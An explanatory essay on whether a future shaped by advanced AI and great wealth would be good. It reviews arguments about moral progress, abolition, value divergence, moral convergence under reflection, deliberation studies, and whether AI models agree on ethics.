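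Billionaires today seem drawn to large projects. Fakti reports that nearly three-quarters of the 111 clients UBS surveyed planned to invest more in "moonshots" such as AI, space and longer life, and a UBS executive said many of them wanted to leave a lasting legacy. Such projects may do a great deal of good, but someone who wants a legacy might not switch to a more useful project that carried another person's name.

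Levies can fund ideological goals as well as kind ones. Forethought gives the example of people who together pay for excessive punishment of wrongdoers, which is worse than if each had spent the money on themselves. People may also prefer to coordinate with a narrower group. A nationalist who values benefits to the nation a hundred times as much as benefits to the world would do better to coordinate with a billion compatriots than with all 10 billion people.

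Ideology may also be a stronger reason than selfishness to doubt that most futures would be very good in absolute terms. Someone who only wants to own galaxies has little reason to care how others live, and could leave everyone on Earth comfortable at almost no cost. But greater wealth would give someone who wants the whole world to live by their creed more power to interfere in other people's lives.

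## Does past moral progress give reason to expect more?

What people do with great wealth depends on what they value, and values have changed enormously in the last few centuries. Slavery was legal in most of the world in 1750 and is now illegal everywhere. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half of countries were by 2010. Women gained the vote in one country after another, mostly since about 1920. Some animals also gained a little legal protection from cruelty.

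An optimist sees a common mechanism behind these changes. If it keeps working after advanced AI arrives, the people who shape the future will have better values than people today and will correct many wrongs that hardly anyone recognises yet. A trend with no known cause could stop at any time, so the argument depends on what the mechanism is.

### What might drive moral progress

The philosopher Peter Singer thinks reasoning drives moral progress. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he argued that evolution gave people concern for their relatives, for those who return favours and, to some extent, for their group. People who live together also have to justify their behaviour to each other. "It benefits me" won't persuade a neighbour, so they look for reasons an impartial person could accept. Someone who admits that their own interests count for no more than a neighbour's will then find it hard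 to explain why the interests of a foreigner, or of an animal that can suffer, should count for less. Singer compared reasoning to an escalator, because people who step onto it can't decide in advance how far it will take them.

But people can also become consistent by caring less. Someone who notices that they pamper dogs and eat pigs could start eating dogs too. Singer's mechanism therefore works only if people already have some sympathy and would rather extend it than withdraw it.

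The philosopher Michael Huemer treats the trend as evidence about morality itself. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), he uses "liberalism" to mean a broad outlook that regards people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes needless coercion and violence. He points out that attitudes to slavery, war, torture, women's suffrage, segregation and empire have all moved in this direction, over centuries and in nearly every country. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today.

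Huemer argues that societies became more liberal because liberal values are objectively correct and people have some ability to see this, much as societies with very different creation myths came to agree about the age of the Earth. He argues that other explanations fail. Genes can't have changed fast enough, since open racism became unacceptable in the United States within a few decades and there is no sign that racists were having fewer children. Culture can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't explain why so many cultures changed in the same way. Local causes can explain single events, such as Abraham Lincoln freeing slaves partly to help win a war. But it would be a strange coincidence if unrelated local causes had ended slavery everywhere, spread democracy and discredited torture.

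Huemer argues that some people in every generation are a little less biased than the rest and notice some of their society's errors, though rarely all of them. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Such people tend to argue better than defenders of the status quo, and many are writers, professors or leaders, so they shift opinion slightly. The next generation starts from there and can notice a few more errors. Huemer expects this process to continue because it doesn't depend on today's values being the right place to stop.

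This assumes that influential people tend to have more moral insight. Clever people can also use their talents to defend whatever benefits them, and Huemer himself quotes Aristotle approving of war to capture slaves.

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell give a less reassuring account in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They argue that people's moral psychology adapts to their surroundings. Where outsiders seem to bring disease, violence or competition for scarce resources, as they often did while humans were evolving, people reserve their concern for their own group. Where life is safe and prosperous, and institutions make it easy to cooperate with strangers, people can extend their concern to outsiders and reason about who else deserves it. But they can lose this inclusive morality quickly, because a demagogue who persuades them that a minority is dangerous or diseased can bring back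 the old response even if the threat is imaginary.

If Buchanan and Powell are right, abundance after advanced AI would help moral progress only if people also felt safe. A very rich society could still fear its neighbours, its own minorities or the technology itself.

### Do good values win arguments?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a popular version of the optimists' case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He says that intuitions about fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy are hard to argue with and build on each other in a way that destructive impulses often don't. It is easy to agree that children shouldn't die of preventable diseases. From there it is a short step to thinking that this goes for everyone's children, and another to thinking that people should work together to prevent these deaths. Amodei believes that steps like these lead to democracy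 and the rule of law, "at least as a statistical tendency", and that AI could get humanity there sooner.

Earlier in the same essay, though, he says the historical tendency for economic development to lead to democracy is very loose, and he sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy and peace. American policymakers once expected trade to make China more liberal as it grew richer, but it didn't. The two parts of the essay are compatible if good values tend to win open arguments but powerful people can prevent those arguments.

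*The Adolescence of Technology*, which Amodei published in January 2026, argues that dictators today are limited by their need for people to carry out their orders, because people are often unwilling to be as cruel as a dictator would like. It warns that automated weapons and surveillance would remove this limit. Amodei also fears that AI systems could use detailed knowledge of individuals to talk most people into almost any ideology. If so, a view could spread across the world regardless of its merits, which would break the link between reasoning and progress that Singer and Huemer rely on.

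In September, Amodei still hoped that AI would bring a renaissance of democracy and freedom, but he called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a sequel in which Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly to keep authoritarian states from building AI first. He would have less reason to worry about this if he thought that liberal values would win no matter who built it. He now thinks that good values have an advantage which people must fight to protect, a weaker claim than that they will win by default.

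### Would any history look like progress to its heirs?

People raised with modern values will naturally approve of a trend towards them. If the world had instead become more pious and obedient since 1700, people raised in it would probably see that change as moral progress too. Forethought adds that moral losses are easy to overlook, because pointing one out often means defending a view that is now taboo.

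A total utilitarian could regard smaller families as an enormous loss. If the American fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, more than a billion people would now live in the United States, and most of them would probably be glad to be alive. Other possible losses are the rise of mass imprisonment and of factory farming, which did not exist in 1900. Huemer struggles to think of any issue on which attitudes have become less liberal, but this may be partly because he looks only at issues that liberals already care about.

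Huemer answers that liberal values don't look like the product of bias. Evolution and culture tend to make people favour their own group, and liberals reject that favouritism. But a value can go against instinct without being correct. Lifelong celibacy also goes against instinct, for example, but few people would call the spread of monasteries a moral discovery.

Defenders can give a better answer by pointing to the judgments of the people affected. People who escaped from slavery rarely wanted to go back, and people who have lived through both war and peace usually prefer peace. They didn't need a liberal education to reach these conclusions. Their testimony is good evidence that some of the largest changes made lives better, which is what matters most for the claim that the future would be very good in absolute terms. It is much weaker evidence that humanity is approaching the values that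 would lead to a near-best future, because nobody can compare a world of ten billion people with one of ten trillion from experience.

### Was the abolition of slavery an accident?

Historians have long disagreed about why Britain, which dominated the Atlantic slave trade in the eighteenth century, turned against it. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the Caribbean sugar colonies were in decline and that Britain's new industrialists no longer gained from protecting them. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave colonies were thriving when Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and that Britain was therefore acting against its own economic interest. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape later estimated that the campaign to suppress the trade cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for sixty years.

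If Drescher is right, moral conviction can defeat a profitable industry, which supports optimism. But such a campaign may also depend on luck. Christopher Leslie Brown points out in *Moral Capital* (2006) that many people disapproved of slavery long before anyone organised against it. He argues that the British movement grew rapidly in the 1780s because the American Revolution had made Britons anxious to prove their virtue. If the American colonies had stayed loyal, there might have been no mass campaign at that time.

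Britain then pressed other countries to follow its example, which weakens Huemer's argument from coincidence. If nearly two hundred countries had each given up slavery independently, they would almost certainly have had some common reason. But if many of them gave in to pressure or copied their neighbours, there are far fewer independent cases. The same applies to other liberal reforms, since countries that trade with each other and want to avoid war have reasons to conform.

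Values that begin as conformity can become sincere. Forethought cites the Mormon Church, which was under heavy pressure from the US government to give up polygamy and did so in 1890, after its president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. A stronger power with worse values could presumably have changed people's convictions in the same way.

A defender can reply that only the timing of abolition was accidental. Vermont banned adult slavery in 1777, and enslaved people in the French colony that is now Haiti freed themselves in the 1790s, before Britain banned the slave trade. With so much opposition to slavery, another movement might have succeeded a few decades later if Britain's had failed.

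Abolition was also easier to reverse than its later success suggests. France ended slavery in its colonies in 1794, but Napoleon restored it eight years later, and it lasted until 1848. In the twentieth century, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, which both had industrial economies, forced millions of people to work. Forethought suspects that today's values would be much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War.

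History has run only once, so nobody can say how often it would lead to abolition if it were repeated. The evidence doesn't show that abolition was a fluke. But because so many countries influenced each other, the worldwide spread of liberal values is much weaker evidence than it first appears that some mechanism reliably produces moral progress.

### Do liberal values depend on an economy that needs people?

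Since 1981, the World Values Survey has asked people in more than 100 countries about subjects such as religion, family and politics. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who founded it, found that as countries industrialise, people tend to become less traditional and religious. As knowledge and services replace manufacturing, people tend to care less about survival and more about self-expression.

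Inglehart's explanation was that people who grow up feeling secure tend to value freedom and tolerance more. If he was right, advanced AI could make people more liberal by making them more secure. Another explanation is that modern economies need educated workers who think for themselves, so liberal societies become richer and others copy them. AI that did these workers' jobs better would remove this advantage. Amodei has a similar fear about democracy. He thinks it ultimately depends on the economy's need for ordinary people, and that it may stop working once they lose this leverage.

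Saudi Arabia and Qatar have grown very rich without becoming secular. This fits the second explanation better, although their values may need another generation or two to change. The oil-rich Gulf monarchies are also an imperfect test, because much of their wealth doesn't come from their citizens' work. Huemer also notes that the aristocrats of the past were rich and secure, yet they oppressed everyone else, so security may help people become more liberal but isn't enough on its own.

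Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, found that countries' values grew less alike between 1981 and 2022. They used seven rounds of the World Values Survey, covering 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part at least twice, and compared answers to 40 questions that appeared in every round. They measured how much national averages differed on each question and how far each country was from the world median, and both measures rose over time. Countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions, most of all on tolerance and obedience. The spread of national averages grew by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% for whether it is important that children learn obedience.

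The changes were large in some countries. In the table below, the figures for Canada and Hong Kong run from 2000 to about 2020, and the others from each country's first survey to its latest. Attitudes to divorce and homosexuality are scored from 0 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable).

| Attitude | Country | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience is important in children | Australia | 39% | 18% |
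| | Pakistan | 32% | 49% |
| Divorce is justifiable | Australia | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| | Pakistan | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Homosexuality is justifiable | Canada | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| | Hong Kong | 0.29 | 0.44 |

Incomes per head in Canada and Hong Kong stayed similar as they rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000. Both places became more tolerant of homosexuality, but Canadians changed faster, so the gap between them grew. Australia and Pakistan, by contrast, moved in opposite directions in their attitudes to obedience. On the seven questions where countries diverged most, average attitudes became more liberal in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but hardly changed in Asia and Africa. Neighbouring countries also became more alike.

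Jackson and Medvedev checked whether the result came from different countries joining the survey over time. Among 33 countries that took part in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values were further apart in each of the later decades than in the 1990s. They found no significant change between the 2000s and the 2010s, so the divergence may have slowed or stopped.

These findings count against the idea that wealth and global contact are moving every country towards the same liberal values. They are weaker evidence against Huemer's argument, because his trend covers centuries and his main examples are slavery, torture and conquest, whereas countries diverged most on questions about sex, family and death. People who disagree about divorce can still agree that nobody may own another person. Even most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies, which would have seemed bizarre two hundred years ago.

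So the worry about AI and the economy remains, but it isn't decisive. It depends on whether people became liberal because they felt secure or because their societies needed them, and the evidence on this is inconclusive.

### Who will speak for those who can't?

Women, workers, colonised peoples and black Americans marched, went on strike, broke unjust laws and sometimes fought, rather than waiting for others to reason their way to justice. Forethought worries that this kind of progress won't reach those who can do none of these things. Farm animals can't organise, and people who are never created can't complain, although some moral views count their absence as a loss. Engineers might also design digital minds that enjoy serving and would never protest, even if their servitude was wrong.

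Huemer's account suggests that protest often works only if the people in power already have a conscience. He argues that Britain had the strength to keep its empire but lost the will, and that Genghis Khan would have executed a Gandhi. If protest depends on an earlier change in what powerful people believe, then concern for others is partly responsible for its success, and that concern might extend to those who can't protest.

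People have also campaigned for others when they had little to gain. Hundreds of thousands of Britons signed petitions against the slave trade, and Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822. But the law still let people kill and eat cattle, and the abolitionists had help from enslaved people. Tens of thousands of them revolted in Jamaica at the end of 1831, and Parliament voted to end slavery less than two years later. It is hard to find a society that gave up something as valuable to it as slavery or meat for the sake of beings who could put no pressure on it. Defenders of the argument from moral progress have answered this objection less well than any other.

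AI could also make it harder for people to defend themselves. A strike works only if someone needs the strikers' labour, and a mass protest is more likely to succeed if soldiers might refuse to fire on it. If Amodei's warnings are right, AI could take away both kinds of leverage. People might keep their rights anyway, because laws and habits can outlast the conditions that produced them and because those in power might believe in those rights. But ordinary people would then depend much more on the goodwill of the powerful, as animals do now.

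## Would people agree about what is good if they reflected for long enough?

If powerful people no longer needed anyone else's cooperation, much would depend on what they came to value after thinking hard about it. Forethought reports that surprisingly many readers of drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what makes the future valuable, coming to want it, and mostly bringing it about. If these readers are right, it matters much less who ends up in charge.

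These readers assume that people who reflect would reach the same view, that this view would be correct, and that they would act on it. The last assumption needs separate evidence, since many people already think they should give more to charity but don't. Agreement also wouldn't show that the view is correct, because everyone could make the same mistake.

### Perfectly rational people

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith claimed that all possible rational beings would want the same things if they had no false beliefs, knew every relevant fact, reasoned without mistakes and had desires that fit together. It wouldn't be enough for his claim if everyone alive merely happened to want as much pleasure as possible, because rational beings elsewhere might want something else. Optimists about humanity's future only need agreement among most of the people who will hold power.

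Smith didn't expect everyone to like the same food. *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel, 1999) explains how Smith could allow for this, using Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. A dislike of spinach is a taste, because someone who has it is happy to eat spinach in any situation where they like it. Opposition to cruelty is an ideal, because it extends to situations where the person would enjoy being cruel. Smith's rational people could have different tastes, but they would have to have the same ideals and agree about which of their preferences were only tastes.

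Much of the disagreement over common-sense utopia depends on this distinction. If reflection led people to treat nearly all their differences as tastes, they would gladly let each other live as they pleased, and a rich, free society might seem close to ideal to almost everyone. That society wouldn't have such wide appeal if people kept strong ideals about how everybody should live.

Sobel also points out that agreement can be more or less detailed. Two people may both want to listen to music, or they may both want to hear the same Rolling Stones album very loud. Almost any two people agree about something if the description is vague enough. A vague agreement that lives should be happy and free would rule out many terrible futures, but it wouldn't settle which of the remaining futures was best.

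Smith's evidence was that moral arguments often end in agreement, including some that once looked deadlocked. Sobel replies that people have often agreed because they had their facts wrong, couldn't safely object, had the same upbringing, or were listening to someone persuasive. Smith would need cases where facts and logic led radically different cultures to agree, not just a history of agreement within one culture.

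Smith has since given up his original argument. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith 2024), he imagines two excellent philosophers called Shinger and Shcanlon, after Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each adjusts their principles and judgments about particular cases until these are consistent, and carefully considers the other's arguments. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who thinks morality consists of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. We can't tell which of them reasoned badly unless we already know which of them is right.

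In 1994 Smith said that people who failed to converge must be guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now accepts that he can't identify either fault without assuming the answer. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* also finds his earlier defence inadequate, because his theory requires unanimity. A single fully rational criminal who still wanted to commit crimes would refute the theory.

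Smith's new argument starts from the idea that an agent is something that forms beliefs and acts on them to satisfy its desires. Agents can be better or worse at this, just as parasites can be better or worse at living off their hosts. Smith thinks this standard implies that every agent capable of reflection has the same moral duties. But excelling as a parasite doesn't make something good to have around, and someone might understand what makes an excellent agent without caring about being one. Even if the argument works, these duties may not settle which of many permissible futures would be best.

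### More cautious hopes

The moral philosopher Derek Parfit was hopeful but less certain. He wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that belief in God had held back moral reasoning, so non-religious ethics was still very young, and nobody could yet tell whether it would lead to agreement, as mathematics has. Sobel notes that this hope weakens Smith's appeal to history. If people reached most of their past agreements on religious grounds, those agreements are little evidence of what secular reasoners would conclude.

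In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued that the best versions of Kantian ethics, consequentialism and contractualism agree about which acts are wrong. He compared their supporters to climbers going up different sides of the same mountain. The supporters would still disagree about why the acts are wrong. This wouldn't matter in practice if the theories agreed about every possible case, but if they agree only about the kinds of case that philosophers have studied, they could imply different things about what to do with a galaxy.

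The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky designed a proposal that could work with limited agreement. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that an extremely powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, adds that the AI should act only to the extent that most people's improved wishes would coincide. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, even if they agreed about little else.

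If people's improved wishes overlapped only a little, such an AI could prevent disasters that everyone would hate and leave everything else to people. That could be enough for a very good future if people mostly managed well on their own. A near-best future would require much more overlap, and the proposal doesn't predict how much there would be.

### Would our descendants want what we would want?

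Another defense of optimism compares the values of future people with those that people today would have after ideal reflection. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, describe three possible relationships between the two. The values are parallel if future people want what we would want after reflecting, anti-parallel if they value exactly what we would disvalue, and orthogonal if they care about things we would consider neutral.

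Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect future people who care about moral reflection to do it better than we can. They will probably be more intelligent, know more about the world, and have more time and better philosophy to draw on. They might even use machines to find out what other beings' experiences are like. All this should bring their values closer to the ones we would hold after reflection. If future people don't reflect, or if their values drift at random, their values should be roughly orthogonal to those rather than opposed, because there are vastly more ways to have different values than to have exactly opposite ones.

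Geometry supports this last step. Suppose we represent a set of values as an arrow in a 100-dimensional space, with one dimension for each thing a person might care about. Two arrows pointing in random directions will nearly always be close to perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for parallel arrows and −1 for opposite ones, will usually be within about 0.1 of zero. But parallel arrows are just as rare as opposite ones, so this argument gives a reason to doubt that values will be hostile but no reason to expect good ones. The case for optimism therefore has to rest on reflection or on the values that people start with.

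Brauner and Grosse-Holz admit that the values people reach through reflection may depend on where they start, and that digital people's values could change especially fast because no biological brain would constrain them. They also accept that people whose values are unrelated to ours could do terrible harm as a side effect, if they were indifferent to beings we would care about. They still conclude that a future in which humanity spreads through space is good in expectation on most welfare-focused views, though not on those that give far more weight to preventing suffering.

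Critics who give suffering special weight think this is too hopeful. Better-informed descendants would probably make better decisions than we would, but their future might still not be good overall. Natural selection favours creatures that want to live and reproduce whether or not their lives are good, and cultures that discourage having children tend to die out. Any civilisation that lasts may therefore be biased towards creating more life, and it could keep this bias however long it reflected.

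The critics also point out that bad things may be much simpler than good ones. If a valuable life needs friendship, knowledge, freedom and joy in the right combination, a future that gets one of them wrong could lose most of its value, whereas intense pain is terrible on its own. Values that are only roughly right could then produce little good and still allow a lot of suffering. This challenges the claim that the future would be very good in absolute terms, but only if nobody with influence tries to prevent the suffering, and preventing torture is one of the easiest things for people with different values to agree on.

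Comparing future values to "our" reflected values is also difficult because people alive today might not agree with each other after reflecting. If a devout Catholic and a secular utilitarian would still hold very different values after reflection, their descendants' values can't match both.

In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano considered only what people want for the long run, which he expected to resemble the moral views they express today. He guessed that these values would be fairly well aligned after reflection. If people bargained successfully, he thought a world shaped by everyone's long-run wishes would be perhaps 10 times worse by his own values than one shaped by his values alone, but probably not 1,000 times worse. He warned that he was relying mostly on academics and intellectuals, who may be unusual.

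If a world run entirely on Christiano's values would score close to 1 by his own standards, his guess implies that a world run on humanity's mixture of values would score about 0.1. That is far above the 0.0001 that common-sense utopia scores on a linear view, but well below the 0.5 needed for a future to count as mostly great. MacAskill has reached a similar figure. He once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be, but Forethought reports that he raised his estimate to between 5% and 10% because of the arguments about agreement and trade.

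### How AI could help people agree

People often disagree about what to do because they disagree about the facts. Two people may differ over whether to legalise euthanasia only because one expects doctors to start pressuring patients to die. Other disagreements come from mistakes in reasoning that a person would admit if someone pointed them out. Advanced AI should be good at settling both kinds of disagreement, and Forethought expects future people to have far more accurate beliefs and make far fewer such mistakes.

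Moral philosophy may also be too hard for humans. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom compared even the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. AI systems could find arguments that no human would think of. Forethought imagines each person running billions of simulations of how their views would develop over millions of years, with different starting points and ways of thinking. A person who saw every simulation reach the same conclusion would have a strong reason to take it seriously.

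But correcting factual errors would bring people to agree only as far as their basic values allow. It could even reveal disagreements that the errors had hidden. For example, a hedonist and a nature lover may agree on rewilding a valley until they learn that most of the animals there suffer.

People might also ask for advice that doesn't question their starting point. Politicians today usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice. Someone could tell an AI to assume that a certain scripture is true, or that only biological humans matter, and to reflect for a million years on that basis. Advisers with different training and personalities could then lead their users to different conclusions without making any factual mistakes.

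### With or without a moral truth

Forethought's main argument against relying on convergence is that, whether or not moral realism is true, we don't have much reason to expect most people to agree on the correct view and be moved by it. Moral realism is the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks.

If moral realism is true, there are moral facts to discover, so people who reason well are more likely to end up with the same moral beliefs. But the truth might seem bizarre or even alien to most people. It might turn out, for instance, that they ought to replace themselves with minds they find repellent. If moral beliefs automatically motivate people, they may prefer not to learn such a truth. If moral beliefs don't automatically motivate them, they may accept it and carry on as before.

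If moral realism is false, the correct view has to depend on people's attitudes. On the simplest version, one outcome is better than another, as far as I am concerned, if I prefer it. Everyone would then have to come to share my present preferences to agree with the correct view, and they can't also come to share everybody else's. A more plausible version is based on what I would prefer after ideal reflection. But if there is no objective moral truth, it would be strange for there to be an objectively correct way to reflect. People would use the methods they liked, and Forethought sees no reason why different methods and starting points should lead to the same view.

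The dilemma is a weaker objection to agreement than it first seems. In its first half, people might well agree about what is good, and the doubt is mainly about whether they would welcome the answer. It is also unclear why the moral truth would be so alien. If human intuitions are a guide to it, it probably resembles them in important ways. If they aren't, it is hard to see what evidence people or AI systems could use to discover it.

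The second half of the argument leaves out a middle possibility, which Forethought mentions when it restates the argument without philosophical labels. Humans might converge with each other because they start so close together, even if aliens and AI systems would not. Forethought replies that humans' common preferences are far too weak to pick out one exact future, and compares agreeing on one to two people choosing the same needle from an astronomically large haystack. That is a good reply if only one exact future will do. On an easygoing view, people who agreed only roughly could still get most of what each valued.

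Some people's values also give weight to other people's values. Christiano sees all his values as partly products of accident, but he is more willing to keep those that come from human biology than those that come from his childhood, and least willing to keep any that depend on his blood sugar today. He also feels obliged to give other people's values some support in return for their support. Someone like this could reject moral realism and still move closer to other people's values by reflecting.

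### How small disagreements add up

Forethought calls the questions that reflection might leave open *free parameters*, after the numbers that a theory doesn't fix. These questions would remain even if everyone became a classical utilitarian and wanted the greatest possible total of happiness minus suffering. People could still disagree about what happiness is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which of the countless possible experiences, most of which nobody has had, are best.

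Other people would have even more to decide, including what makes a life go well, whether anything matters besides how well lives go, how much of one good makes up for the loss of another, and how quickly the value of each good levels off. People could also reflect in different ways, depending on how far they trust intuitions over simple theories and how far they are willing to move from their starting views.

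Suppose that there are ten such questions, each with two answers, and that after reflection 80% of people give the majority answer to each. If the questions are independent, the share of people who give the majority answer to all ten is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107,

or about 11%. Two people picked at random agree on any one question 68% of the time, because both are in the majority 64% of the time and both in the minority 4% of the time. They agree on all ten only about 2% of the time.

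The 11% figure assumes that people's answers to the questions are independent. If the same 80% of people were in the majority every time, they would agree about everything. Real moral views come in clusters, so the true figure would probably be higher, but many questions about future minds don't yet belong to any cluster. It also matters how much value is lost with each disagreement. An average person in the example is in the minority on two of the ten questions. If each wrong answer lowers a future's value by 5%, a future with two of them keeps about 90% of its value and is still near-best, but if each lowers it by 90%, the future keeps only 1%.

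So if a fussy view is correct, free parameters are a strong objection to expecting near-best futures. They give much less reason to doubt that people would agree on a future without poverty, disease or war. Forethought imagines two groups who each list improvements in order of priority. The top items may be the same on both lists, and it could take a very long time to get through them. Eventually the groups would face a choice where pursuing the first group's best future rules out the second group's.

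### Does reflection bring people together?

People may seem to agree today only because they have reflected so little. Forethought pictures reflection as at least partly a random walk through a space of possible moral views. Two people who start from the same spot can't be far apart after ten metres, but after a hundred miles, a small difference in direction will leave them a long way apart.

A simple model shows that the dispute depends on whether reflection pulls people towards a common view. Two people start with the same view, and each round of reflection moves each of them one step in a random direction. After n rounds, the typical distance between them is about √(2n) steps, which is 14 steps after 100 rounds and 141 after 10,000. If each round also moves them both 1% of the way towards the same fixed point, the typical distance settles at about 10 steps, even if they started a thousand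 steps apart.

A realist will say that moral truth provides this pull. Human nature might provide some of it without any moral truth, since nearly everyone who thinks about agony finds it bad. The pull could easily be strong on some questions and absent on others, such as which of two blissful computations is better. It might also weaken if people come to have less human nature in common. Forethought notes that people with advanced technology could become "post-humans" or upload themselves and modify their minds in many different ways.

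Reflection may not lead to a fixed destination. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that people can't forever try to approximate the self they would become in ideal conditions, and that they have to create themselves, often here and now. A person might become one kind of self after a thousand years in a monastery and another after a thousand years of travel and argument. They can't ask their ideal self which to choose, because the choice determines who that self will be. If reflection partly consists of such choices, two people could end up with different values without either having missed anything.

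### What philosophers think after years of reflection

Nobody has observed ideal reflection, but professional philosophers have reflected on ethics much more than most people. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers, mostly from English-speaking universities, 100 questions, and 1,785 philosophers responded. On which acts are right, 32% accepted or leaned towards deontology (which emphasises duties), 31% towards consequentialism and 37% towards virtue ethics. About 62% favoured moral realism and 26% opposed it.

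They agreed more about some practical questions. About 82% thought abortion is permissible in ordinary cases, and 75% thought capital punishment is impermissible. But 48% favoured eating meat, while about 45% favoured a vegetarian or vegan diet.

These results suggest that a few decades of careful thought are not enough to produce agreement about moral theory. They are weaker evidence about what a million years of better thought would do. Philosophers also have professional reasons to disagree, since defending a new position usually helps a career more than repeating a colleague's. Where they do agree, the cause may be that most of them live in liberal societies and have liberal colleagues, rather than that they have reflected.

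People may disagree partly because they considered the same questions in different orders. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave philosophers and other educated people moral dilemmas in different orders, such as whether to kill one person to save five. The order affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, even when the researchers encouraged them to reflect first. So people can reflect sincerely on the same cases and come away with different views. This is evidence about human limits, though, since an ideal reasoner could consider the cases in every possible order.

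### Deliberation among ordinary people

The political scientist James Fishkin has spent decades running deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of the public reads balanced briefings, discusses them in small groups and questions experts. Researchers survey the participants before and after. In 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five major issues, and compared them with a control group. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals. For instance, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before they could apply to live in the country fell from about 80% to about 40%.

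Talking doesn't always have this effect. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in groups with others from their own city. The Boulder groups became more liberal and most of the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative. People agreed more within their groups, but the two cities moved further apart.

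Participants in the first study had balanced materials and met people who disagreed with them, whereas those in the second talked mainly to people like themselves. How much agreement reflection produces may therefore depend on who reflects together. Both studies lasted a few days at most and dealt with policies, on which new facts can change minds. They support the claim that better information and fair discussion would settle many political disputes, but they didn't test whether people with different ultimate values would come to hold the same ones.

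AI can already help with this kind of discussion. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained an AI mediator that read the opinions of people in a small group, drafted a statement they might all support, and revised it in response to their criticisms. Across experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided after the process. However, the mediator was meant to produce wording that everyone could endorse, and people can endorse the same wording while still wanting different things, as two sides often do when they sign a treaty.

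### Do AI models agree with each other?

If AI systems are going to advise people on ethics, it matters whether different systems give the same advice. In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (2025), Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen asked seven language models who was to blame in more than 10,000 personal disputes described on Reddit. Each model was fairly consistent when asked again, but the models often disagreed with each other.

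In a second study that year, *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen had three models discuss 1,000 of these disputes. When the models answered at the same time and then saw each other's verdicts, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in at most about 3% of cases, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs in 28–41%. When the models took turns, the order strongly affected GPT's and Gemini's verdicts. Agreement in these debates therefore depended partly on how readily each model changed its verdict and which model answered first, and neither has anything to do with which verdict was right. Much newer models have replaced all three and might behave differently.

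In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked AI models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, and used the choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. They found that more capable models had more similar values. This may be because the models had learned from much of the same text and been through similar training, rather than because intelligence leads to common values. A better test would use capable systems that had learned from very different cultures and had not been trained towards a particular moral outlook. If they still came to agree after long reflection, that would be much stronger evidence that something besides a shared background leads to common values.

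## Would people act on what they came to believe is good?

Even if everyone reached the correct moral view, they might behave much as before. The case for optimism therefore requires that moral beliefs motivate people strongly enough to change how they use vast resources.

### Wanting what is best, whatever it is

Suppose Maria and Tom both pay for wells in poor villages, and each believes this is the best use of their money. Then both become convinced that mosquito nets would save far more lives for the same cost. Maria switches to nets, but Tom keeps paying for wells because he always wanted villagers to have clean water. Philosophers would say that Maria wants to promote the good *de dicto*, meaning whatever it turns out to be, while Tom has a *de re* motive, meaning he wants one particular good thing.

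Tom isn't selfish, and a world full of people like him could be a very good place to live. But the best use of a galaxy may be something nobody alive has thought of. Only people like Maria would pursue it just because they had learned it was best. Forethought adds that someone with her motive also has a reason to find out what is best.

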